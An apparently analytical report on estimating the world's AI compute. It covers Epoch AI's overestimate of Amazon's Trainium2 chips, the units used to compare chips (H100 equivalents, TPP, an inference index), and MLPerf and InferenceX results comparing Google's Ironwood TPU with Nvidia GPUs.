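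Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in a database it released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. On 5 February, Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed". The estimate had been too high, at about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. On 23 March, Epoch AI replaced its estimate with Amazon's figure.

The error came mainly from the guessed share. The table shows how the total changes with the share and with the number of chips at the two sites. The lower site count, 820,000, assumes that New Carlisle still had only the roughly 500,000 chips that the head of Amazon's cloud division mentioned in October.

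| Chips at the two sites | Share of all Trainium2s | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 million | 41% | 2.5 million |
| 1.03 million | 50% | 2.1 million |
| 1.03 million | 74% | 1.4 million |
| 820,000 | 41% | 2.0 million |
| 820,000 | 59% | 1.4 million |

A 50% share would have given 2.1 million. The published 2.5 million therefore implies either a share of about 41% or a higher site count than Epoch AI later listed. If the site count was right, the true share was about 74%. Even with the lower site count, a 41% share would have given a total 40% too high.

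Other evidence available at the time pointed to a larger share. Amazon had said that Trainium2 revenue rose 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after Project Rainier's first buildings opened. If all the new revenue came from Rainier, the project accounted for 60% of Trainium2 revenue that quarter. SemiAnalysis had also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of the chips than Amazon's own services did.

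A supply-chain forecast was much closer. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies roughly 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of almost 1.4 million over the two years. The close match is partly luck, since the forecast was nearly a year old and some of the chips would not have reached data centres by the end of 2025. But it shows that an estimate covering the whole supply can avoid the guess that caused the error.

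Epoch AI later reworked the data-centre calculation using ranges instead of single guesses. It put Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2s at 70–85% and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s at 60–90%. Multiplying these puts the two sites' share of all Trainium2s at 42–77%. The model's central estimate was 1.9 million Trainium2s, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's count falls near the bottom of that interval.

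### Doubts about the site counts

The two site counts may also have been too high. Amazon cools the New Carlisle buildings directly with air, so there is no visible cooling equipment to measure. Epoch AI instead estimated the site's power from permits and other evidence, and judged from roofs and generators when each building had opened. Its estimate for the first seven buildings, 300,000 H100e, equals about 450,000 Trainium2s, close to Amazon's October figure. The increase to 714,000 by December came from four more buildings that looked complete, but Amazon had not confirmed that chips were running there.

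Reports disagree on whether Project Rainier's 500,000 chips were all in Indiana. The head of Amazon's cloud division placed them there, but Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* described nearly 500,000 chips across several American data centres, and Semafor's *AWS' massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* reported another site in Pennsylvania. In February 2026, Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 Highlights Accelerating AWS Infrastructure Spending* still called Rainier a 500,000-chip cluster, though it may have been repeating the earlier number. However, Data Centre Magazine also reported that Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2s by the end of 2025, which fits Epoch AI's count.

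Epoch AI's figures are hard to reconcile. In its revised timeline, Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half. The total by the middle of 2025 is 750,000, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of the number already at the two Rainier sites. That would have left no Trainium2s for Amazon's other data centres, but SemiAnalysis estimated that about 15% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity predated these sites.

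The same problem appears in March 2026. The New Carlisle estimate for that month, 686,000 H100e, equals more than a million Trainium2s. With the 320,000 Trainium2s in Mississippi, the two sites would have had about 1.35 million, nearly as many as Amazon had counted across all its sites seven weeks earlier. New deliveries could explain some of this, and the newer buildings may contain Trainium3s. Otherwise, the site estimates are too high or their opening dates are too early.

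### What "landed" leaves open

Amazon's figure is more reliable than any outside estimate, but "landed" does not make clear whether the chips were running. Amazon also called them "fully subscribed", which Epoch AI takes as a sign that they were. If so, the number delivered was higher than Amazon's figure. Converge Digest changed "landed" to "deployed" without evidence for the change.

The number is also a minimum, because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. He would probably have said 1.5 million if the count had reached it. The figure seems to describe early February, so some chips may have arrived after the end of December. Undelivered chips and late arrivals affect the year-end total in opposite directions, and Epoch AI suggests an error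 range of about 10%.

None of this makes the January estimate of 2.5 million plausible. For it to be right, Amazon would have needed another 1.1 million chips that had not yet "landed", almost as many as Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make in all of 2025. Amazon's accounts would not have revealed the mistake, though. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so the extra chips would have cost about $4.4 billion, which is small compared with the roughly $200 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026.

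In December 2025, Amazon had announced more than a million Trainium2s in production, according to *Amazon's Trainium2 Chip Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025). That earlier figure was consistent with both 1.4 million and 2.5 million, so it couldn't settle the question.

### Amazon's other chips

Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips differ by a factor of five. A SemiAnalysis chart implies that Amazon produced about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds that year. Subtracting some 300,000 Trainium2s would leave about a million older chips.

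The disagreement has a limited effect on the compute estimate, because each older chip is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. A million of them would equal 300,000 Trainium2s, or 18% of the compute in Amazon's own chips. If there were only 200,000, the share would be about 4%.

Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its model for lack of evidence, so its total for Amazon's chips will fall further short as shipments grow. Morgan Stanley forecast production of about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025, but Jassy said in February 2026 that Amazon had "just started shipping" them, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*. He expected customers to reserve nearly all the supply by mid-2026.

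### Implications for the TPU estimate

The TPU estimate also depends on a share that no company publishes, Google's share of Broadcom's accelerator revenue, but an error in that share changes the estimate less. For Trainium2, Epoch AI knew the size of part of the fleet and divided it by a guess at that part's share of the total, so using 41% instead of 74% nearly doubled the result. For TPUs, Epoch AI knows Broadcom's total accelerator revenue and multiplies it by Google's share. If that share was 100% in fiscal 2025 instead of about 90%, the estimate would rise by only about 11%.

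The price of a TPU leaves more room for error. Price alone would make the TPU count 1.8 times too high only if Google paid about $21,000 for an Ironwood instead of $12,000. At the production costs estimated by Epoch AI, that price would give Broadcom a gross margin of 74–79%, well above the range Epoch AI considers plausible. Several smaller errors in the same direction could still add up to a large one.

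The Trainium2 error also gives a reason to doubt the narrow range around the TPU estimate. If the median of almost 4 million H100e were 1.8 times too high, the true figure would be about 2.2 million, far below the 3.1 million at the bottom of the 90% interval. But one bad estimate of another company's chip, made by a different method, doesn't show that such a large error is likely for TPUs. Google's data centres can't yet provide an independent check, because Epoch AI infers which TPU models they contain partly from its own estimates of what Google bought.

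## Converting different chips into one unit from their specifications

Every estimate of computing power in the previous sections multiplies a number of chips by a rating from the manufacturer's specification sheet. The total can therefore vary widely with the choice of rating, even when the chip count is exact. Suppose one company owns a million Ironwoods and another owns a million B300s. Measured by peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the Ironwoods provide 48% of the combined computing power. Their share falls to 24% when measured by peak speed with 4-bit numbers, assuming they run no faster with 4 bits than with 8.

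A chip's specification sheet lists its peak speed at several precisions, its memory size, its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read that memory) and the speed of its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators, takes its performance figures from these sheets. Many of its fields are empty because a figure is missing or doesn't apply.

### Dense and sparse ratings

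Nvidia often lists two speeds for the same precision. The higher speed, labelled "with sparsity", applies only when two numbers in every group of four in a matrix are zeros, which the chip can skip. The lower speed, called dense, doesn't depend on zeros. Developers have to prune a model deliberately to give it the required pattern, so the dense figure is the better guide to ordinary work.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without. Ironwood's rating of 4,614 trillion is also without sparsity, so the correct comparison is with the H100's lower rating, which gives 2.3 H100e. Dividing by the higher rating gives only 1.2, and making that mistake for every TPU would cut Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 from almost 4 million H100e to about 2 million.

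Halving a chip's sparse rating doesn't always give its dense rating. Nvidia rates each B300 in a GB300 rack at about 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity and 15 quadrillion without, so halving the sparse rating would give 10 quadrillion, a third below the dense rating. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* avoids this problem by using only dense ratings.

### Ironwood and the B300 at 8 and 4 bits

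The table gives dense ratings in quadrillions of operations per second, counting each two-die B300 package as one GPU.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | no 4-bit mode |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6, if no faster than at 8 bits |

An Ironwood is 92% as fast as a B300 with 8-bit numbers but only 31% as fast with 4-bit numbers. Some of this gap exists because Nvidia designed the B300 to run three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit, instead of the usual twice as fast.

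The B300's main arithmetic advantage over the B200 is that it is about 50% faster at 4 bits, since their 8-bit speeds are about the same. This adds almost nothing to the B300's value in H100e, although the B300 costs 10–20% more than the B200.

Google's next TPU generation is much closer to the B300 at 4 bits. The TPU 8t performs 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. That is 84% of the B300's rate. If the 8t runs half as fast with 8-bit numbers, it is 26% faster than the B300 at that precision. The large 4-bit gap therefore applies only to Ironwood and earlier TPUs, and it will matter less as eighth-generation chips make up more of Google's total.

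How much the gap matters also depends on how much work developers can do in 4 bits. NVIDIA used both 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic when it ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, on GB300 systems. If half of a job's operations ran at each precision, a B300 would average 7.5 quadrillion operations per second, because the slower 8-bit half would take three-quarters of the time. An Ironwood would still do 4.6 quadrillion, or 62% as many.

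Storing a model's numbers in 4 bits can help even a chip that has no fast 4-bit arithmetic. The model takes up half as much memory as it would with 8-bit numbers, so the chip has less data to read. An Ironwood could therefore benefit from 4-bit models, though this would not appear in its peak speed.

### Memory

Two chips with the same arithmetic speed can serve very different numbers of users because of their memory. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When it reads a prompt, it can process many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. But it writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its stored results for the earlier text. The arithmetic units often wait for that data, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

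| Chip | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ironwood | 2.3 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The H200 counts as one H100 equivalent (H100e) because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, although the H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth. The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, is the extreme case. It counts as about a seventh of an H100, but it has more memory and bandwidth than an H100 and could be faster for work that depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

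Ironwood and the B300 differ in bandwidth by about as much as they do in 8-bit speed, so H100e compares them fairly for work limited by either. But the B300 has 50% more memory, so it can hold a larger model or more users' conversations.

Over the longer term, memory has fallen behind arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic speed had doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory size and bandwidth had doubled about every four years. Over eight years, those rates would multiply speed by 11 and memory size and bandwidth by 4. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The B300 is an exception, with 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, 3.6 times its memory and 2.4 times its bandwidth.

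### How many chips can work as one

Large models don't fit on a single chip, so operators divide them among several. The chips then have to exchange data for every token, and ordinary data-centre networks are slow for this. Nvidia and Google build faster private links, called NVLink and ICI respectively.

An H200 server usually links eight GPUs through NVLink, while a GB300 rack links 72. A larger group can keep one copy of the model where smaller groups would each need their own, which leaves more memory for users. As a rough guide:

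requests that fit = (memory of all linked chips − memory for the model) ÷ memory per request

A hypothetical 500 GB model would leave 628 GB free on eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. That is about 79 GB per GPU. On a GB300 rack, which has 20,736 GB, the same model would leave about 281 GB per GPU. Each GPU in the rack therefore has 3.6 times as much room for requests as an H200, although it has only twice as much memory.

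Google can connect up to 9,216 Ironwood chips and Nvidia's GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs, but these numbers aren't directly comparable. Each Ironwood links directly only to its neighbours, so data for a distant chip must pass through others on the way. In the GB300 rack, switches connect every GPU to every other.

Operators can also get different results from the same chips by arranging them differently, which a unit based only on chip specifications would not reflect. TechRadar reports that Google's new TPU 8tx system uses the same accelerator chip as the 8t, with the same speed and memory, but a different network, which Google claims cuts delay by up to half. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an operator assigning some GPUs to read prompts and others to write answers. Both groups then do more useful work, though their peak speed and bandwidth stay the same.

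### Why Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed

Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it believes the major laboratories use 8-bit formats widely. A 4-bit standard would give the B300 a large advantage even in work that developers still do in 8 or 16 bits, while a 16-bit standard would leave out the 8-bit hardware they already use.

The choice still lowers the count for chips without 8-bit arithmetic. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits would count as only half an H100. Half is reasonable for work that would run in 8 bits on a chip that supported it, but too low for a training run in 16 bits.

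Epoch AI says its conversions are approximate and most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. It notes that one H100e of AMD's MI300X may be more or less useful than one H100e of TPU v6 or B300, depending on the job. This caveat matters more now that AI companies use more of their chips for inference.

H100e totals are easier to estimate because the unit ignores memory. An estimator doesn't need to know how many Hopper GPUs were H200s, and the split between B200s and B300s matters little. A unit that included memory would describe the chips better, but it would depend on these splits, which are the parts of the Nvidia estimate that outsiders know least about.

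### Total processing performance

The United States uses a different measure in its export rules for AI chips, total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × number of bits

The rules use dense speeds and whichever precision gives the highest result. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The October 2023 version required a licence to export data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China, a threshold just below the TPP of Nvidia's older A100.

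Multiplying by the number of bits makes TPP less sensitive to precision than a plain count of operations. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would have the same TPP as an H100, but it would count as only half an H100e. Supporting a lower precision raises a chip's TPP only if its speed more than doubles when the number of bits halves, as the B300's does at 4 bits.

The table compares each chip with an H100. The 4-bit row uses the H100's 8-bit speed because the H100 has no 4-bit mode.

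| Measure | Ironwood | B300 | TPU 8t | Ironwood as a share of B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (H100e) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2, if half its 4-bit speed | 92% |
| TPP | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 62% |
| 4-bit speed | 2.3 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 31% |
| Memory size | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 67% |

TPP is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which precision the owner will use, but, like H100e, it ignores memory. The H20's TPP of about 2,400 was half the licence threshold, so Nvidia could sell the chip in China even though its memory was faster than an H100's. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips.

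The choice between TPP and H100e also affects estimates of how quickly chips improve. Using TPP, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips.

Some of that later growth may come from the choice of unit. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's 2025 price ranges, an H100 cost $26,000 and a B300 cost $43,500. At those prices, a dollar spent on B300s bought about 50% more 8-bit speed than a dollar spent on H100s, but nearly 130% more TPP. Only buyers who used the 4-bit mode got the larger gain.

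### An index for inference

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by the inference work they could do. It adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps.

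The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the assumed workload. Each request has an already cached context of 262,000 tokens, about as long as several novels, and the model handles about 1,000 new tokens. This is typical of an agent that has read many files and takes one more step. The cache saves the chip from processing the old text again, but it takes up a lot of memory, and the chip must read from it for each new token.

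By this index a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a larger advantage than it has in any hardware figure used by H100e or listed under memory. It has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. The GB300 is also linked in a larger group of GPUs, which lets it use more of its memory for requests, and it gains speed from a 4-bit mode that the H200 lacks.

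Epoch AI estimates that a next-generation Vera Rubin GPU will have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. NVIDIA gives the new platform a 4-bit speed of 50 quadrillion operations per second, which is 3.3 times the B300's dense rating. Epoch's capacity estimate probably rises less than the arithmetic speed because Rubin has faster memory than the B300 but no more of it.

### Different growth from the same chips

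Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's sales data and finds that capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The peak 8-bit speed of the same chips grew only 2.6-fold. On average, each H100e in the world's stock could therefore serve about 77% more of these requests than a year earlier.

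The 90% interval for the growth in inference capacity is 4.2 to 5.1. It covers uncertainty about how many chips of each model vendors shipped, but not the choice of workload. With the same shipment estimates, assuming shorter requests could give a result outside that range.

Other estimates assume shorter requests. Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumed that all the world's GB200s and GB300s ran one open model, Kimi K2.6. It tried prompts of 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens, each with a 1,000-token answer, and required at least 35 tokens per second for each user. The speed requirement also affects the result, because a chip can serve more people at once if each accepts a slower answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, uses recorded coding tasks in its AA-AgentPerf test. According to NVIDIA, requests in that test range from 5,000 to 131,000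 tokens and average about 27,000. The index assumes a context about ten times that average.

It isn't obvious which chips would gain from a shorter context. Each request would need less memory, which would reduce the advantage of chips with a lot of memory. But arithmetic would take up more of the time, and the B300 would benefit from its 4-bit mode. The index assumes the longest context, which suits agents that work on large collections of documents or code better than a chatbot that answers short questions.

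The index also leaves out software quality and the efficiency of particular models. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, a Blackwell GB300 achieved only about half its modelled rate. If other chips come closer to their modelled rates, Blackwell's share of real capacity could be lower than its share in the index.

Growth in total inference capacity will probably slow, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the whole stock grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales measured in H100e have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rates of the two measures already differ less for new chips than for the stock.

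### How the unit changes each vendor's share

Blackwell chips made up about 50% of the world's peak 8-bit compute in mid-2026 and about 73% of its inference capacity by the index. Ironwood made up about 14% of inference capacity.

Based on the estimates in earlier sections, Ironwood probably made up less than 14% of the 8-bit total. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would grow to about 32 million by mid-2026 at a rate of 2.6-fold a year. Broadcom shipped about 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter of 2026. If it shipped as much in the first quarter, and another million H100e of Ironwoods in late 2025, there were at most 3 million H100e of Ironwoods by mid-2026.

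| Chips | Share of peak 8-bit compute | Share of inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| B300 and GB300 | — | 47% |
| B200 and GB200 | — | 26% |
| All Blackwell | 50% | 73% |
| Ironwood | about 9% (rough calculation) | 14% |
| All other chips | about 41% | 13% |

Ironwood and Blackwell each have a share of inference capacity about 1.5 times their share of 8-bit compute. Ironwood's lack of a fast 4-bit mode therefore doesn't seem to be much of a disadvantage for this workload, probably because memory and links between chips matter so much. The estimate of 3 million H100e is too uncertain to show which of the two gains more, though a lower figure would mean that Ironwood does.

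The older and smaller chips in the last row lose the most. They include Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, earlier TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Huawei's Ascends. Per H100e, they have less than a quarter of the inference capacity of Blackwell or Ironwood. Changing the unit therefore moves more of the total from old chips to new ones than from Google to Nvidia.

Nvidia's share still rises, from a little over 60% of total compute in H100e, according to Epoch AI, to 73% of inference capacity from Blackwell GPUs, before counting any Hopper GPUs. The share held by TPUs may hardly change. If TPUs grew from almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 by another 2 million in the first half of 2026, they would have about 19% of the 8-bit total. If the older half of them also did as poorly as the other chips in the last row, TPUs would have about 17% of inference capacity.

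Nvidia gains at least ten percentage points with the same number of GPUs, so the gain can't be evidence that anyone miscounted chips. The choice of unit also affects how chip owners rank. Even if the estimates of what each company bought are exactly right, a company that bought most of its GPUs in 2026 will rank higher by inference capacity than by H100e, and one with many H100s or TPU v5s will rank lower.

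## Measured performance of TPUs and GPUs

A specification sheet gives a chip's maximum speed, while a controlled test measures how much work the chip actually does. Testers run the same model and task on each system, then count the tokens produced per second or time the training run. A good test also fixes or reports the software, the numerical precision, the batch size (the number of requests a chip handles at once) and how quickly each user gets an answer.

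Response speed matters because operators can trade it for total output. A chip serving 200 users reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, so it produces many tokens, but each user waits longer for the next one. With 10 users, the same chip answers each user faster but produces far fewer tokens overall.

### The InferenceX tests of Ironwood

MLPerf is a widely used set of tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Chip vendors choose which tests to enter. Google entered its older v6e, but not Ironwood, in version 6.0 of the inference tests, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. In September 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported the first inference results for Ironwood from outside Google, measured on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark.

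The tests compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, and all three chips used 8-bit numbers. The token counts include the prompts.

| Measurement | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
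| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Across most response speeds, Ironwood did not beat Nvidia's chips on raw throughput. It led by about 5% at 20 tokens per second per user, a slow setting where its users also waited longest for an answer to begin. At 100 tokens per second, its estimated cost per token was about 19% below the B200's and 34% below the B300's. The B200 was cheaper at a few settings, including one with a median response time of about 30 seconds.

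The costs come from SemiAnalysis's model of what it costs to own and run each chip, not from measurements, and the firm sells the model's details. The published results give a cost of $1.03 an hour for an Ironwood that Google uses itself. The other ratios in those results imply about $1.21 an hour for an Ironwood owned by an outside customer, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

Ironwood's advantage over the B200 at 100 tokens per second would disappear if it cost an outside customer $1.48 an hour, 23% more than the figure used in the model. Estimates of Ironwood's price differ by more than 23%, although the chip is only part of the hourly cost.

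Dividing each chip's implied hourly cost by its cost per token gives the number of tokens it produced per hour, which is the figure needed to compare computing power. At 100 tokens per second per user, an Ironwood produced about 86% as many tokens as a B200 and 82% as many as a B300. At 20 tokens per second per user, it produced 105% as many as either. Ironwood's 8-bit rating is 92% of the B300's, so H100e was a fair guide to relative speed in this test.

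### Precision, software and the choice of model

The 8-bit comparison leaves out the fast 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Ibarra and colleagues report that Nvidia keeps its lead when its GPUs use 4-bit numbers, with some loss in answer quality. An operator who accepts that loss would get more performance from a B300 than these results suggest.

The main tests also ran every chip in a simpler arrangement, with the same chips processing prompts and generating answers. Nvidia's GB300 racks did better with separate groups of chips for the two jobs. At medium response times, they then did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwoods in the simpler arrangement, even with the TPUs priced at Google's internal cost. Google had used separate groups in its own data centres for years, but its software for outside customers did not yet fully support this arrangement.

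Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours preparing that software for Qwen3.5. One set of changes, made specifically for InferenceX, raised throughput by 13.3% when handling four requests at once. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* criticises this kind of work in other benchmarks, saying that participants often submit software built for the test, which does not reflect ordinary performance. The TPU software was still in private beta in September, so most outsiders could not have repeated the result.

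A TPU's performance depends more on the choice of model than a GPU's does. The Ironwood TPU multiplies matrices in blocks 256 numbers wide, and its software fills any narrower block with zeros. Meta's Llama 3 8B uses a width of 128 in its attention step, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, so at least half of the matrix unit's work in that step is wasted. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a width of 64, which wastes at least three-quarters. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller blocks, so they waste very little of their work this way.

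Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new software. A company has good reason to start with models that suit its chip, so Qwen3.5's results may be better than an average model's.

### The November results

In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported results for four models on longer tasks in which a model works as an agent over many turns.

| Model | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
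|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X, all at 8 bits |
| Qwen3.5 | Higher than the GB300's at 8 bits; about equal to the GB300's at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 1.15 to 2.5 times those of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; competitive with the GB300 rack |
| Muse Spark Open | Competitive, although Meta designed the model for GPUs |

With separate groups of chips processing prompts and generating answers, Ironwood now beat the GB300 on Qwen3.5 at every response speed when both used 8-bit precision. The task differed from September's, so software doesn't explain all of the change, but two months of work had removed a large part of the TPU's disadvantage.

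At September's implied hourly costs, an Ironwood would need to produce 1.87 times as many tokens per dollar as a B300 to match its output per chip. The range for GLM-5.2 runs from below 1.87 to above it, so these results don't show that an Ironwood does more work than a B300.

Nvidia responded with a new GB300 entry using 4-bit numbers. Shan and colleagues write that its performance per dollar was still 1.64 times worse than Ironwood's at 8 bits over most of the range, but they also report rough equality for the same model. The two results are hard to reconcile, though the comparison may have shifted as each company submitted new software. Shan and colleagues also expect that Nvidia could regain a slight lead with its 4-bit entry.

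### Kimi K3 and the modelled rate

A real GB300 running Kimi K3 reached only about half the rate that Epoch AI had modelled for its inference index, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. If every chip reached half its modelled rate, each vendor's share of inference capacity would stay the same. By the index, all Blackwell GPUs together have about 5.2 times the capacity of all Ironwood TPUs. If Blackwell GPUs reached half their modelled rate, that ratio would be 2.6 if Ironwoods reached their full modelled rate, and about 10 if they reached only a quarter of it. A test of the GB300 alone can't show which of these ratios is closest to the real one.

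Real throughput also depends heavily on how an operator sets up the system. NVIDIA (2026) compared its GB300 and Rubin GPUs on Kimi K3 using MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of how well a system serves many users. In both entries, each user received at least 50 tokens per second.

| | GB300 | Rubin (provisional result) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
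| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 |

Nvidia advertised the Rubin result as more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt. The difference per GPU is 28-fold, but Epoch AI's index rates a Rubin GPU at only about 2.2 times a GB300. Much of the gap probably comes from the configuration of the GB300 system, which was handling one request per GPU. An estimate of the world's GB300 capacity based on this system's entry would be far too low.

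### Training speed in MLPerf

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. MLCommons repeats each measurement, drops the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest, which still leaves an error of very roughly 5% for language models, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

The November 2026 round, version 6.1, included Ironwood. The best comparison between Ironwood and Nvidia's chips is on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that MLCommons (2026) added to the tests in June. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* list the times below. Multiplying each time by the number of chips gives chip-minutes, the total chip time each run needed.

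| System | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 Ironwoods | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| 4,096 Ironwoods | 2.62 | 10,700 |
| 8,192 Ironwoods | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| 1,024 GB300s | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| 8,192 GB300s | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| 10,240 GB300s | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| 1,024 Rubins | 4.14 | 4,200 |

In systems of 8,192 chips, Ironwood was 90% as fast as the GB300, close to the 92% expected from their 8-bit ratings. The gap appears wider in the smaller systems, where 2,048 Ironwoods needed 25% more chip-minutes than 1,024 GB300s, making each Ironwood about 80% as fast. That comparison slightly favours Nvidia, because the larger Ironwood system loses more time to communication between chips.

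Ironwood did worse in a new test of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Google trained Qwen3.5 on coding tasks in 18.02 minutes with 640 Ironwoods. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, took 22.78 minutes with 256 of Nvidia's GB200s, which are older than the GB300. The TPUs needed about twice as many chip-minutes. Part of the difference comes from Google's larger system, since Hardwareluxx found that adding chips helped much less on this test than on DeepSeek-V3. Google's model also scored 76.5%, well above the required 69%, so it may have trained for longer than necessary.

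Software can change these rankings within months. In June, 8,192 GB300s took 2.02 minutes on DeepSeek-V3, according to Nvidia. The November time was 24% shorter with the same number of GPUs, though a different company may have submitted it. Ironwood's November time beat the GB300's June time by 16%. Hardwareluxx reports that software alone has made Nvidia's systems 20–85% faster since the previous round, depending on the model.

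The evidence is also limited. Only four of Google's ten entries used TPUs, and they covered just two models. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) notes that Nvidia was the only vendor with results on every test. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 runs lasted under two minutes, so they don't test how well a system handles the chip failures and restarts that occur in a run lasting months.

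Older results are much less favourable to TPUs. *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* (Blocks and Files, 2024) reports that in November 2024, 512 of Google's v6e chips took 102 minutes on a task that 64 Blackwell GPUs finished in 193 minutes. Per chip, Blackwell was more than four times as fast, compared with the factor of about 2.7 expected from the 8-bit ratings. Karl Freund, the analyst who made the comparison, called such per-chip calculations "dangerous and inaccurate" because larger systems run less efficiently. The result is also dated, as both the chips and the software have since changed.

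### UBS's claim about training

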